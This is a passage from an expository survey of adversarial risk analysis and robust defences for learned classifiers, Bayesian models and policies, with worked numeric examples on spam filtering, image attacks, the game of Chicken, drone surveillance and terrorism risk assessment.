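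Surprisingly, ACRA did better under attack than the ordinary filter did without one. Naveiro and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to fewer false alarms. The ordinary filter flags some legitimate messages because they look like spam. Under ACRA's model of the attacker, a spammer would probably have altered such a message before sending it, so ACRA gives little weight to the possibility that the message is unaltered spam. The "prize" message in the example above got through for the same reason. All of ACRA's figures come from attacked mail, so the experiment doesn't measure what ACRA would lose if spammers stopped inserting words.

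The test attacker also closely matched the one the defender assumed. His gain from delivery was 5, and her distribution for it had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. His cost per word and his liking for risk were also at the centres of her distributions, and he inserted at most one word, as she expected. He was stronger than a real spammer in one respect, because he knew the true probability that the filter would flag each message.

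Naveiro and colleagues then partly relaxed this match by varying the spammer's belief about his chances of detection. They compared ACRA with a game-theoretic filter that treated this belief as known. ACRA did better when the spammer's true belief was far from the assumed one. When the two were close, the filters performed similarly, though ACRA did worse if the defender had exaggerated her uncertainty. ACRA's accuracy stayed above 89 percent when the researchers drew the spammer's beliefs from the same family of distributions that ACRA used, and above 87 percent when they drew them from a different family. These tests support including uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs, but they did not vary his aims, his costs or the kind of attack.

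### Larger attacks

If the spammer can change any of n words, there are 2ⁿ possible originals, so with 54 words the sum has far too many terms to compute. Limiting the spammer to k inserted words reduces the number of originals to roughly nᵏ. The defender can reduce the work further by summing over a random sample of the originals and stopping as soon as the total is clearly above the threshold for flagging. With half as many samples as originals, ACRA's accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 90.5 percent, and the median running time halved. With a tenth as many, accuracy fell to 84.1 percent, still higher than the ordinary filter's.

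This made it practical to test attacks with up to two inserted words on three collections of mail. The table gives the results for ACRA with half as many samples as originals.

| Collection | Ordinary filter, accuracy | ACRA, accuracy | Ordinary filter, spam missed | ACRA, spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% | 100% | 30.5% |
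| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% | 100% | 5.7% |

Inserting two words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter on two of the collections. The filter was still 80 percent accurate on Ling-Spam because most of that collection is legitimate mail.

### Simulating attacks in use and in training

ACRA in this form needs a generative classifier, one that models how often each message occurs in each class. Many strong classifiers, including most neural networks, model only the probability of the class given the input. *Protecting Classifiers from Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the distribution of original inputs given the observed input. If the defender can draw samples from that distribution, she can classify the plausible originals rather than the altered input.

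For protection in use, they draw these samples by approximate Bayesian computation, a way of working backwards from an observation by simulation alone:

1. Draw a clean input.
2. Draw a possible attacker from the defender's distributions, solve his decision problem, and alter the input as he would.
3. Keep the original input if its altered version is close enough to x′, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough originals, and base the classification on them.

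In the two-word example, an average of 76 out of 1,000 simulated messages would contain both words. Of these, 56 would be "prize" messages with "meeting" inserted, 2 would be unaltered spam and 18 would be legitimate. The estimated probability of spam is 58/76, or 76 percent, which matches the formula. The defender can use this method without a formula for the forecast, as long as she can simulate an attack. But with hundreds of features, almost no simulated input comes close to x′, so she must run a very large number of simulations or accept poor matches.

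For larger problems, Gallego and colleagues move the simulation into training. The defender draws attackers from her distributions, simulates their attacks on her training examples, and fits the classifier to the results. The classifier must be differentiable because she finds the attacks using gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output. Once trained, it can be used without further simulation. The method resembles adversarial training, but the defender trains against attacks from a range of plausible attackers rather than only the most damaging attack.

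### Attacks on Bayesian predictive models

The methods described so far use probabilities to represent uncertainty about the attacker, but their predictive model has a single fitted set of parameters. A Bayesian predictive model also represents uncertainty about the parameters. It updates a prior distribution over them on the training data to obtain a posterior distribution, then averages predictions over that posterior. If plausible parameter values give different predictions for an input, the averaged prediction is less confident. A system can use that lack of confidence to decide when to refer a case to a person.

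Some researchers hoped that this averaging would make the models harder to attack. According to Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, recent attacks show that it gives no such guarantee. They cite three papers:

- *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) gives an attack on Bayesian neural networks called PGD+. Half of its steps make the prediction less accurate, and the other half raise its entropy, a measure of how widely the prediction spreads its probability over the classes.
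- *Evasion attacks against Bayesian predictive models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) covers attacks on the whole predictive distribution as well as on point predictions.
- *Poisoning Bayesian inference via data deletion and replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) concerns an attacker who removes or copies training records.

The last kind of attack can be hard to notice. Suppose a defender estimates a fraud rate from ten records, three of them fraudulent, starting from a prior that treats every rate as equally likely. Her estimate is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33 percent. If the attacker deletes two of the fraudulent records and copies two honest ones, her estimate falls to (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 17 percent, even though there are still ten records, all genuine.

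Attacks on uncertainty matter most when the defender uses that uncertainty to choose an action. In the example of the approaching object, she might let the system act alone when it is confident and wait for a human when it isn't. An attacker could exploit this rule without changing the most probable class. He could raise the system's uncertainty about harmless objects until there are more cases than the human can check, or lower its uncertainty about a disguised object so that the system acts alone.

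### One model for both kinds of protection

Arce and colleagues describe the attacker with a channel, p(x′ | x, θ), which is the probability that the attacker turns the input x into x′ when the model's parameters are θ. The channel is an attack forecast for a learned component. Because it depends on θ, it allows for an attacker who reacts to the model.

Protection in use starts from a model trained normally on clean data. For each received x′, the defender averages her predictions over the originals that the channel makes plausible. Arce and colleagues use the training inputs as candidate originals. For each sampled value of θ, training input xᵢ gets the weight

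wᵢ = p(x′ | xᵢ, θ) / (sum of the same quantity over all training inputs).

If the channel gives two candidates probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 of becoming x′, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being malicious, the prediction is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725.

An "offline" version of this defence weights all sampled values of θ equally, while an "online" version gives more weight to those that explain x′ better. Suppose a second value of θ predicts 0.3 for the same input, and its channel probabilities sum to 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the first. The offline version predicts the plain average, about 0.51. The online version gives the first value four times the weight of the second and predicts 0.64.

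Protection in training changes what the model learns. The defender assumes that each training label yᵢ came from an unseen attacked copy of xᵢ, and replaces the usual probability of the label with

average over x′ from the channel of p(yᵢ | x′, θ).

The posterior then favours parameters that predict well across the attacks she considers likely. She doesn't have to model how inputs arise or reconstruct the original inputs from those she receives, so predictions are as fast as those of an ordinary Bayesian model. Arce and colleagues use a one-variable example to prove that protection in training and protection in use generally lead to different predictions, even when both assume the same channel.

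Adversarial training is the limiting case of the second defence in which the channel puts all its probability on the most damaging permitted change and the defender keeps only the best-fitting θ, with no prior preference among parameter values. For example, a model might give the right label a probability of 0.9 under a mild attack and 0.2 under the worst one. If the channel makes the mild attack four times as likely, the average probability is 0.76, but adversarial training uses only the 0.2.

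In practice, Arce and colleagues maximise a simpler lower bound, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities. In this example the bound corresponds to a probability of about 0.67, so the approximation makes training somewhat more pessimistic than the forecast alone justifies.

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an input, is a limiting case of protection in use. It arises when the channel adds random noise and the defender treats every possible original input as equally likely and uses a single value of θ.

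The framework does not specify how to construct the channel. Naveiro and colleagues derive their forecast from the spammer's gains, costs and beliefs. Arce and colleagues mostly add random noise to a standard attack algorithm or train a second neural network to generate attacks. Neither of these channels includes the attacker's costs, so the defender would still prepare for attacks that the attacker has no reason to make. The defender could add those costs to the channel, but the experiments do not test this.

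### Why an earlier sampler is inconsistent

An earlier method, *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018), also aimed at a posterior distribution that takes the attacker into account. It alternates between two random draws. With L as the learner's loss, D the clean data, D̃ the altered data, c the cost of altering them and α the weight on that cost, the method draws

- parameters θ with probability proportional to exp(−L(D̃; θ)) · p(θ), which favours a low loss;
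- altered data D̃ with probability proportional to exp(+L(D̃; θ) − α · c(D̃, D)), which favours a high loss.

This is a form of Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn given the current value of the other. It produces draws from a joint distribution of the two unknowns only if both formulas are conditional probabilities of the same joint distribution.

Arce and colleagues prove that no such distribution exists. The first formula requires the joint distribution to have the form exp(−L) · p(θ) · g, where g may depend on the data but not on θ. The second formula then follows only if g is proportional to exp(2L − α · c), which is a contradiction because L depends on θ. The only exception is a loss that splits into one term for the parameters and another for the data, and a model with such a loss could learn nothing from its data.

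Suppose there are two parameter values, A and B, and two datasets, 1 and 2. A fits dataset 1, B fits dataset 2, and everything else is equal. The learner's formula makes the matching pairs, A1 and B2, more probable than the mismatched ones, and the attacker's formula makes them less probable, so no assignment of probabilities to the four pairs can satisfy both. The sampler may still produce a useful classifier, though Arce and colleagues make no claim about how well it performs. But its draws do not come from a posterior distribution, so a defender should not use their spread to decide how confident to be.

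### How the unified framework performed

Arce and colleagues tested Bayesian neural networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy when the attacker could change an image by a total length of up to 2.

| Defence | No attack | One-step attack | 50-step attack | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training on one-step attacks | 87% | 44% | 14% | 60% |
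| Training on one-step attacks with added noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 84% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 86% | 70% | 87% |
| Training on a learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% | 83% |
| Protection in use, online version | 89% | 83% | 81% | 84% |

The second and third rows give the most informative comparison. Both defences involved training on equal parts clean images and images attacked with the same one-step method, and the main difference was the random noise. Noise raised accuracy under the 50-step attack from 14 to 67 percent. However, adversarial training normally uses several steps rather than one, so the results don't show that the new defences would beat its standard form.

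The assumed attackers matched the actual ones less closely here than in the spam experiment. The mixture defence was trained on one-step attacks with a total length of 1 and three different objectives, and on images with only random noise. It was still robust against 50-step attacks of twice that length. The learned attacker had no fixed attack method. But every attack in the test used the model's gradients and had a limit on total length, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who puts a sticker over part of the image.

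In another test, the researchers mixed digits with pictures of clothing, which the model had not been trained to classify. The system kept the half of the images with the most confident predictions and rejected the rest. The attacker tried to lower the model's confidence on the digits and raise it on the clothing. At every attack strength, the two training defences, one using a mixture and the other a learned attacker, classified more of the kept images correctly than protection in use did.

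The regression defences helped much more on wine quality data than on California house prices. On the wine data, the 50-step attack raised the undefended model's typical prediction error from 0.75 to 15.19. The error rose only from 0.74 to 1.09 with the mixture defence, and from 0.79 to 0.90 with training on a learned attacker. On the house prices, the same attack raised the undefended model's error only from 0.20 to 0.43. The mixture defence made the error under attack worse, at 0.52. Training on a learned attacker reduced it slightly, to 0.41, but raised the error on clean data from 0.20 to 0.33. A defender using the house price model would have had little reason to protect it against this attack.

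The defences also differ in running time. Protecting the model during training raised the time for each batch of MNIST images from 2.48 to 4.69 milliseconds and did not slow predictions. Protecting it during use raised the time for each prediction from 1.6 milliseconds to almost 2.5 seconds, even though the defence searched only 100 training images for possible originals. That delay would be too long for a car approaching a stop sign. On the regression data, which have far fewer inputs, predictions with this defence took only about five times as long as usual.

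### Learned policies

A policy is a rule that selects an action in each situation, and its actions affect which situations come next. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which specifies the possible states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state. A system can learn a policy by Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step. Ordinary Q-learning treats an opponent as part of the environment. If the opponent changes behaviour, the stored estimates become wrong, and the system suffers losses while it relearns them.

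Gallego, Naveiro and Ríos Insua add an attacker to this model in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2019), and call the result a threatened Markov decision process. The next state and the reward now depend on the attacker's action as well as the defender's, and she has a forecast π(a | s) of what he will do in state s. The system stores a separate estimate Q(s, d, a) for each combination of her action d and his action a. After a step in which the reward is r and the next state is s′, it replaces Q(s, d, a) with

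(1 − η) · Q(s, d, a) + η · [ r + γ · max over d′ of Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, d′, a′) ].

η sets how quickly the system learns, γ sets the weight it gives future rewards, and the sum runs over the attacker's possible actions a′ in the next state. The defender picks the action d with the highest average Q under her forecast. This rule follows the logic of adversarial risk analysis but uses learned estimates instead of known utilities.

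She may also be unsure what type of opponent she faces. In that case, she starts with a probability for each type. After each round, she multiplies each type's probability by the probability that an opponent of that type would have acted as he did, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Her forecast is the average of the forecasts for each type, weighted by these probabilities.

A repeated game of Chicken illustrates both steps. Two drivers, a defender and an attacker, head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Suppose the defender's payoff is 0 if both swerve, 1 if only the attacker swerves, −2 if only she swerves, and −4 if they crash. Driving on is better for her when the probability that he swerves exceeds 2/3. She considers two types of attacker equally likely, a cautious one who swerves 90 percent of the time and a stubborn one who swerves 10 percent of the time.

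She first forecasts a 50 percent chance that he will swerve, so she swerves. If he swerves too, the probability that he is cautious rises to 90 percent, and her forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. If the stored estimates equal the payoffs for one round, driving on is now worth 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 4 = 0.10, and swerving is worth −0.36. With η = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the stored estimate for both swerving rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.045. In the next round she drives on. An ordinary Q-learner would have to try driving on, and risk crashes, to learn that it had become the better action.

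This advantage depends on having the right types. Suppose the opponent sets a trap by swerving ten times and then always driving on, so he is neither cautious nor stubborn. After the ten swerves, she is almost certain that he is cautious. Each time he drives on, the odds that he is cautious fall by a factor of nine, so it takes ten crashes to undo the evidence from ten swerves, and she loses 40. She would recover sooner if she gave less weight to old observations or included a type that changes its behaviour. Either change would make her slower to take advantage of an opponent who is cautious.

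The threatened Markov decision process also assumes that the decision maker observes the state correctly. An attacker who feeds the policy false sensor readings can make her choose an action for the wrong state, even if her forecast is good. She would then have to infer the true state from the altered reading at every step, whereas the protected classifiers make a similar inference for a single input.

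## Guarding against a set of attacker models

To make a single attack forecast, the defender must be precise about things she may know only roughly. In the last version of the small example, she thought the cost of tampering with both channels was equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 20. Suppose she is now confident that the range is 10 units wide but knows only that its lower end is between 9 and 12. If the lower end is 9, the cost is below 14 half the time, so the attacker attacks fusion with probability 0.5. If it is 12, the probability is 0.2. She therefore can't settle on one forecast, though she knows more than a minimax defender uses.

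An ambiguity set is a set of probability distributions that the defender cannot choose between. Her set contains every distribution in which an attack on both channels under fusion has a probability p between 0.2 and 0.5. Her problem would reduce to ordinary adversarial risk analysis if the set had only one member, and to plain minimax if it contained every possible distribution.

### Three rules and two answers

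Let Π be the ambiguity set and L(d, π) the expected loss of option d under forecast π. One rule picks the option with the best worst-case expected loss:

min over d of [ max over π in Π of L(d, π) ].

Statisticians call this rule gamma-maximin when they state it in utilities. Another rule uses regret, which is how much more she expects to lose than she would with the best option for the same forecast. She picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

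min over d of max over π in Π of [ L(d, π) − min over d′ of L(d′, π) ].

A more cautious analyst can report every option that is best under at least one forecast in the set, and discard the rest, rather than pick a single option.

As before, the attacker sees her choice, attacks the image if she relies on the classifier, and does nothing if she waits.

| Defender's choice | Expected loss, p = 0.2 | Expected loss, p = 0.5 | Largest regret |
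|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier alone | 20 | 20 | 13.2 |
| Fused image and radar | 6.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Wait for human confirmation | 9 | 9 | 2.2 |

The worst-case loss is 11 for fusion and 9 for waiting, so she waits under the worst-case rule. The regret is 2 for fusion and 2.2 for waiting, so she chooses fusion under the regret rule. An analyst who declines to pick reports both options and discards the classifier, because fusion is best when p is below 5/14 (about 0.357) and waiting is best above it.

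The worst-case rule depends only on the upper end of the range. It would give the same answer if the lower end were zero, because it leaves out what she gives up by waiting on a quiet day. The regret rule includes both mistakes. Her loss is 2 higher with fusion than with waiting when p is 0.5, and 2.2 higher with waiting than with fusion when p is 0.2. With two serious options whose losses change linearly with p, the regret rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of the range, which is 0.35 and falls just below the threshold.

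A wider range makes the worst-case rule look worse. If p could be anything from 0 to 0.36, she would still wait. Waiting protects her from an extra expected loss of 0.04 but could cause one of 5.

The regret rule has a different flaw. An option she would never choose can change her choice. Suppose someone offers her a trap for attackers, with an expected loss of 13 if p is 0.2 and 8 if p is 0.5. The trap's largest regret is 6.2, so she rejects it. But adding it raises fusion's largest regret to 3, because the trap has a lower expected loss when attacks are common. Waiting still has a largest regret of 2.2, so she now waits.

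### Testing an answer before changing the rule

An analyst can also use a set of attacker models to test an answer reached by other means. *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2016) recommends starting with the equilibrium and checking whether it holds under reasonable changes to the attacker's aims and beliefs. If it doesn't, the analyst moves to adversarial risk analysis and checks that answer in the same way. If that fails too, she collects more information to narrow the set. She uses a rule such as minimum regret only when no more information is available, and then reports the decision with a warning that it is not robust.

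In their example, an organisation planning a trip can take a safe but expensive route, a dangerous route with protection, or the dangerous route without it. If the attacker's aims and beliefs are known exactly, the equilibrium choice is the safe route. To test this choice, they let the attacker's gain per unit of damage and his beliefs about that damage vary within intervals, and solved the game again for 1,000 random draws. The safe route failed the test because it was best in only 31.0 percent of the draws, compared with 45.4 percent for the protected route and 23.6 percent for the unprotected route.

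Treating the same intervals as uniform distributions, the researchers forecast that the attacker would strike the protected route with probability 0.406 and the unprotected one with probability 0.764. The organisation dislikes risk, so they used a scale that weights large losses disproportionately. On that scale, the expected losses were 14.7 for the protected route, 20.1 for the safe route and 81.2 for the unprotected one. The protected route remained the best in all 100 repetitions when they varied the shapes of the distributions.

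This second test was easier to pass than the first. It changed how probability was spread within each interval but not the intervals themselves, and averaging over an interval smooths out most of the variation that had upset the equilibrium. Still, the answer has some room for error, because with the published losses, the attack probability on the protected route would have to exceed about 0.62 before the safe route became better.

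### Attackers at several levels of reasoning

A defender may also be unsure how deeply the attacker reasons and how much he knows about her defence. *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information* (Rothschild, McLay and Guikema, 2012) presents a level-k model in which the attacker gets partial information about the defence from a signal whose probabilities depend on the defender's choice.

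*Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (McLay, Rothschild and Guikema, 2012), a companion paper by the same three researchers, makes the model robust to uncertainties that people can bound but cannot easily describe with probabilities. According to Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, the analyst sets an upper and a lower limit for each uncertain parameter, then calculates the outcome under the worst combination of limits.

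In the small example, suppose the attacker glimpses the defender's equipment and believes what he sees. With probability m he mistakes fusion for the classifier alone and attacks only the image, which costs her 6. Otherwise he attacks both channels with probability p. Fusion's expected loss is then

6m + (1 − m)(4 + 14p).

If m lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and p between 0.2 and 0.5, the worst combination for fusion is m = 0.1 and p = 0.5, which gives a loss of 10.5. Waiting still gives a loss of 9, so she waits. His mistakes reduce her loss from fusion, so if she were sure that m was above 0.4, she would choose fusion even under the worst-case rule.

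The worst combination is a single attacker who has both the best observations and the lowest costs. Assuming such an attacker is reasonable if good equipment provides both advantages. If the advantages are unrelated, the combination is unlikely and the rule is too pessimistic.

The same approach works when the attacker sees nothing and the defender doesn't know his level. In the previous version of this problem, she gave equal probability to a level-1 attacker, who attacks the image, and a level-3 attacker, who expects fusion. Now she doesn't assign probabilities to the two levels, and knows only that a level-3 attacker attacks both channels with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

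| Defender's choice | Level 1 | Level 3, p = 0.2 | Level 3, p = 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier alone | 20 | 5.6 | 11 | 14 |
| Fused image and radar | 6 | 6.8 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Wait for human confirmation | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

The rules again lead to different choices. Waiting has the best worst case (9.5), and fusion has the lowest maximum regret (1.5). This time fusion is clearly ahead on regret, because it is close to the best option at both levels.

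*Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024), which concerns messages hidden in ordinary files, presents two ways to assess risk. An analyst can average the risk over attackers at several levels, or take the highest risk over a set of plausible attacker strategies.

### Partial information about the attacker's aims

Sometimes the defender can rank the attacker's preferences but not quantify them. Roponen, Ríos Insua and Salo (2020), in *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information*, use stochastic dominance and decision rules to forecast attacks from such information. One attack stochastically dominates another if, for every level of gain, it gives the attacker at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one. An attacker who prefers more gain to less would choose the dominant attack over the other, so the defender can rule out the dominated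 one without knowing the attacker's utility function.

They illustrate the method with a military planning case, in which the defender protects a supply company from an attacker who uses drones to watch it and to find targets for artillery. The numbers below are invented for a simpler version of the case. A small drone finds the company with probability 0.3, and the defender shoots it down with probability 0.1. A large drone finds the company with probability 0.5, and the defender shoots it down with probability 0.4. The large drone is more likely to find the company but also more likely to be shot down, so neither drone dominates the other.

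Let w be the value of a found target to the attacker, measured in lost drones. The small drone is worth 0.3w − 0.1 to him and the large one 0.5w − 0.4, so he prefers the large one when w is above 1.5. If the defender knows only that w is at least 3, she can be certain he will choose the large drone. If she knows only that w is at least 1, he could choose either, and the probability she assigns to the large drone could be anything from 0 to 1. She then needs a decision rule such as minimum regret. The method of Roponen and colleagues also allows for incomplete information about the preferences and beliefs of every party, including the defender.

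### All distributions within a distance of the data

A learned component usually comes with thousands of training examples rather than a short list of attacks. Distributionally robust optimisation builds an ambiguity set around those examples. Let P̂ be the distribution that gives each training example equal weight. The defender solves

min over d of [ max over Q with W(Q, P̂) ≤ r of the average loss of d under Q ],

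where W is a distance between distributions and r is the radius of the set.

A common choice for W is the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand multiplied by how far it moves. Shifting one tenth of the examples by 1 unit takes at most 0.1 of work, as does shifting all of them by 0.1. The set of distributions within r of P̂ is called a Wasserstein ball.

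A limit on the average movement differs from a limit on each input. Suppose every input is about 0.54 from the boundary between the classes, like the one in the earlier linear example. An attacker who may move each input by at most 0.1 cannot change any prediction, but one who may move inputs by 0.1 on average can push about 19 percent of them (0.1/0.54) just over the boundary and leave the rest unchanged.

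The calculation has an equivalent form that explains how the attacker would spend his budget. For the usual kinds of loss, the inner maximum equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + average over examples i of max over z of [ loss(d, z) − λ · distance(z, zᵢ) ] }.

Here λ is the penalty per unit of movement. The attacker alters an example only if the extra loss exceeds the penalty for the move, and the minimisation finds the λ at which he uses exactly his budget. In the example λ is about 1.86, where the penalty for moving an input across the boundary equals the loss from the one error it adds.

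In ordinary statistics, the radius allows for the training data being only a sample. It can shrink as the sample grows, because a larger sample usually resembles its source more closely. A radius that allows for an attacker is the average distance he can move each case, which depends on his budget, the cost of a change and the number of cases he must cover. The defender cannot learn any of these from clean training data, however much she has. If she sets the radius by a statistical formula, she will therefore make it smaller as her data grow, even though the attacker's budget stays the same.

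The measure of distance also has to reflect how difficult or expensive each change is for the attacker. A pixel-by-pixel distance would not do this for a sticker on a road sign. The radius also stays the same whatever the defender decides, even though her decision may determine whether an attack is worth making.

The ambiguity set in the small example is a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15 around a forecast of 0.35 for the attack on both channels, if we leave out the image attack (which never benefits the attacker against fusion) and set the distance between attacking and not attacking to 1. The ball then contains the forecasts from 0.2 to 0.5. The defender would choose fusion if she considered only the forecast of 0.35, but under the worst-case rule she waits whenever the radius is above about 0.007.

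### A surveillance planner that narrows its set

A defender who acts repeatedly can learn which attacker models to discard. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) presents a planning method for a drone that moves between locations and senses what is there. Each location holds one of several kinds of threat, such as a radar that transmits continuously or one that switches on and off. The drone starts with a probabilistic model of each kind but doesn't know which kind is where.

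They use a robust Markov decision process, in which the planner knows only a set of possible models for the rewards and the next state. The value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over a of min over θ in U of [ r(s, a; θ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a; θ) · V(s′) ],

where a is the aircraft's action, U is the set of threats still possible at its location, r is the reward, and γ is the weight on the future. The sum runs over next states s′. After each sensing action, the planner proceeds as follows:

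1. It updates the probability of each threat at that location by Bayes' rule.
2. If one threat is probable enough, it removes all the others from U.
3. Otherwise it removes only the threats whose probability has fallen below a lower limit.
4. At regular intervals it recalculates the policy with the smaller sets.

The equation takes the worst threat separately for every state and action, a property called rectangularity. This makes the problem solvable one step at a time. It also adds pessimism, because the planner may assume an aggressive radar for one action and a passive sensor for another, even though the location can contain only one of them.

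Choi and Li compared three planners on a grid of 12 locations with three kinds of threat. The "most probable" planner acts as if its best estimate for each location were correct, and the "fixed set" planner never removes a threat. The table gives averages over 100 runs, with 2,000 steps per run in the first test and 3,000 in the second. An exposure is any time the threat detects or otherwise compromises the aircraft.

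| Test and planner | Information gathered | Exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, shrinking set | 5,882 | 39 | 9,861 |
| First, most probable | 6,780 | 241 | −7,782 |
| First, fixed set | 1,488 | 90 | 191 |
| Second, shrinking set | 7,335 | 77 | 4,417 |
| Second, most probable | 8,415 | 109 | −154 |
| Second, fixed set | 3,210 | 88 | −1,998 |

The fixed-set planner always used the one sensing mode that was tolerable against every threat. It gathered little information and was still exposed more often than the shrinking-set planner, which could eventually pick the best mode for each threat. The shrinking-set planner also took less computation, about 32 milliseconds per step in the first test compared with 47 for the fixed-set planner. In a third test, the shrinking-set planner earned the highest total reward on every network tested, including networks of 40 locations.

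The total reward depends on penalties that Choi and Li chose. In the first test, trusting the best guess gained 898 more units of information but led to about 202 more exposures. Considering only these two quantities, that exchange is worthwhile if the penalty per exposure is less than about 4.4 units, but the immediate penalty in the test was 50. The second test used less regular distributions and different penalties, and its totals varied widely from run to run.

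For a fixed policy, with the mission's other statistics held at their current values, the true expected value is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value that the planner calculated, as long as every location's set still contains its true threat. The true threat must therefore be among the models that the aircraft started with. If the set at each of 12 locations has a 1 percent chance of having lost the true threat, the guarantee could fail with a probability of up to 12 percent.

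Choi and Li do not model the threat as a decision-maker, which is a more important limitation for a defender with a deliberate opponent. The kind of threat at each location never changes, and the planner never restores a model it has removed from the set. Suppose an opponent imitates a harmless threat, so that each reading is three times as probable under the harmless model as under either of the other two. Starting from equal probabilities, the harmless model reaches 99 percent after five readings. If the planner removes the other two models at that level, the opponent can then behave as he likes, and the planner will never reconsider the dangerous models. In the game of Chicken, the defender could recover from a similar trap after enough crashes.

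### Worst cases over named variables

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar, Katt and colleagues, 2026) combines probabilities and worst cases in another way. Its method keeps a posterior distribution over how good each option's outcome would be, and takes the worst case only over variables the decision maker has named. For a doctor choosing a treatment, one such variable might be a cholesterol reading.

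Let U(d, x, v) be the outcome of option d for a patient with ordinary characteristics x and named variables v. The robust value of d is

min over v′ within ε of v of U(d, x, v′),

and the robust choice is the option with the highest robust value. Suppose treatment A has an outcome of 10 at the measured reading but falls to 4 within the permitted range, while treatment B has an outcome of 8 and never falls below 7. A is better at the measured reading and B is the robust choice. A larger ε can only lower the robust values, so a decision maker who sets it too small will think her choice safer than it is.

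The method needs a posterior over the function U because nobody knows U exactly. The analyst can draw many plausible versions of U, find the robust choice under each, and count how often each option is chosen. If B is the robust choice in 700 of 1,000 draws, it has a 70 percent probability of being the robust choice. The method then selects the new data point expected to most reduce uncertainty about the robust choice. When ε is zero, this becomes an existing method that selects data to identify the best option without any perturbation.

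Harikumar and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three options, one of which had outcomes that varied more smoothly than the others. They began with 100 training points, used each method to choose more points from a pool of 299, and judged the resulting decisions on 500 cases. With ε at 0.3, their method did better than five others over 5,000 perturbed samples, as measured by the average, the worst case and the worst tenth of outcomes. Those samples followed the method's assumptions about which variable could move and how far, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when someone names the wrong variable.

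Despite its title, the paper does not assume a deliberate opponent. Harikumar and colleagues describe the calculation as a Stackelberg game against an adversary, but they explain that in scientific settings the adversary is a technical device for getting worst-case guarantees. For example, no opponent manipulates a patient's cholesterol reading in response to the treatment. A defender could use the same calculation against an attacker who can alter only certain inputs, but it would not account for what the attacker gains or loses by attacking.

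### Does the set only relocate the guess?

One objection is that a defender who could not justify one probability now has to justify two, the lower and upper ends of the range. In the example, raising the lower end from 0.20 to 0.22 changes the regret rule's answer from fusion to waiting, which makes it as fragile as a single forecast of 0.35 with a threshold of 0.357. The worst-case answer, waiting, is less fragile because it doesn't depend on the lower end and changes only if the upper end falls from 0.5 to below 0.357. But a defender who wants to wait can nearly always get that answer by widening the range.

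A Bayesian critic would go further and argue that the set adds caution but no information. If the defender thinks all values of p between 0.2 and 0.5 are equally likely, she can average them to get 0.35, at which fusion has an expected loss of 8.9 and waiting has 9. For a single decision judged by expected loss, only this average matters. The critic would say she should express caution through her utilities instead, as the organisation planning its trip did.

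The best answer to the sceptic is that some conclusions hold for every set of attacker models she might reasonably choose. Fusion loses at most 18 and the classifier loses 20 once the attacker has seen it, so she can reject the classifier whatever p is. To choose between fusion and waiting, she only needs to know whether p is above 5/14, which is easier to argue about than the whole distribution of the attacker's costs. The regrets also limit the value of learning p to at most 2 units if she would otherwise choose fusion and at most 2.2 if she would otherwise wait.

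Limits can be easier to defend than probabilities when they rest on something physical, such as the price of the cheapest transmitter that could deceive the radar, but not when they come from the same experts who could not supply a distribution. In a 2026 master's thesis on the cyber resilience of small and medium-sized firms, Rajala found that choosing parameters was a considerable challenge when applying adversarial risk analysis to a specific case. Replacing each parameter with a range would avoid some false precision, but the analyst would still need evidence for the limits of each range.

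## Can attackers of learned systems be predicted?

Specialists in terrorism risk have argued since the 2000s over whether anyone can put a probability on an intelligent opponent's acts. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers had developed for accidents at nuclear reactors. Its basic formula is

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence of success,

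and experts supply the probabilities. In 2008 the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* found the usual tool, a tree of possible events with a probability on each branch, insufficient on its own for modelling terrorists. Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues (2010) defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Every probability depends on what the assessor knows, they argued, so judging what a terrorist will do is not fundamentally different from judging whether a valve will fail.

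### What the attacker knows and the analyst doesn't

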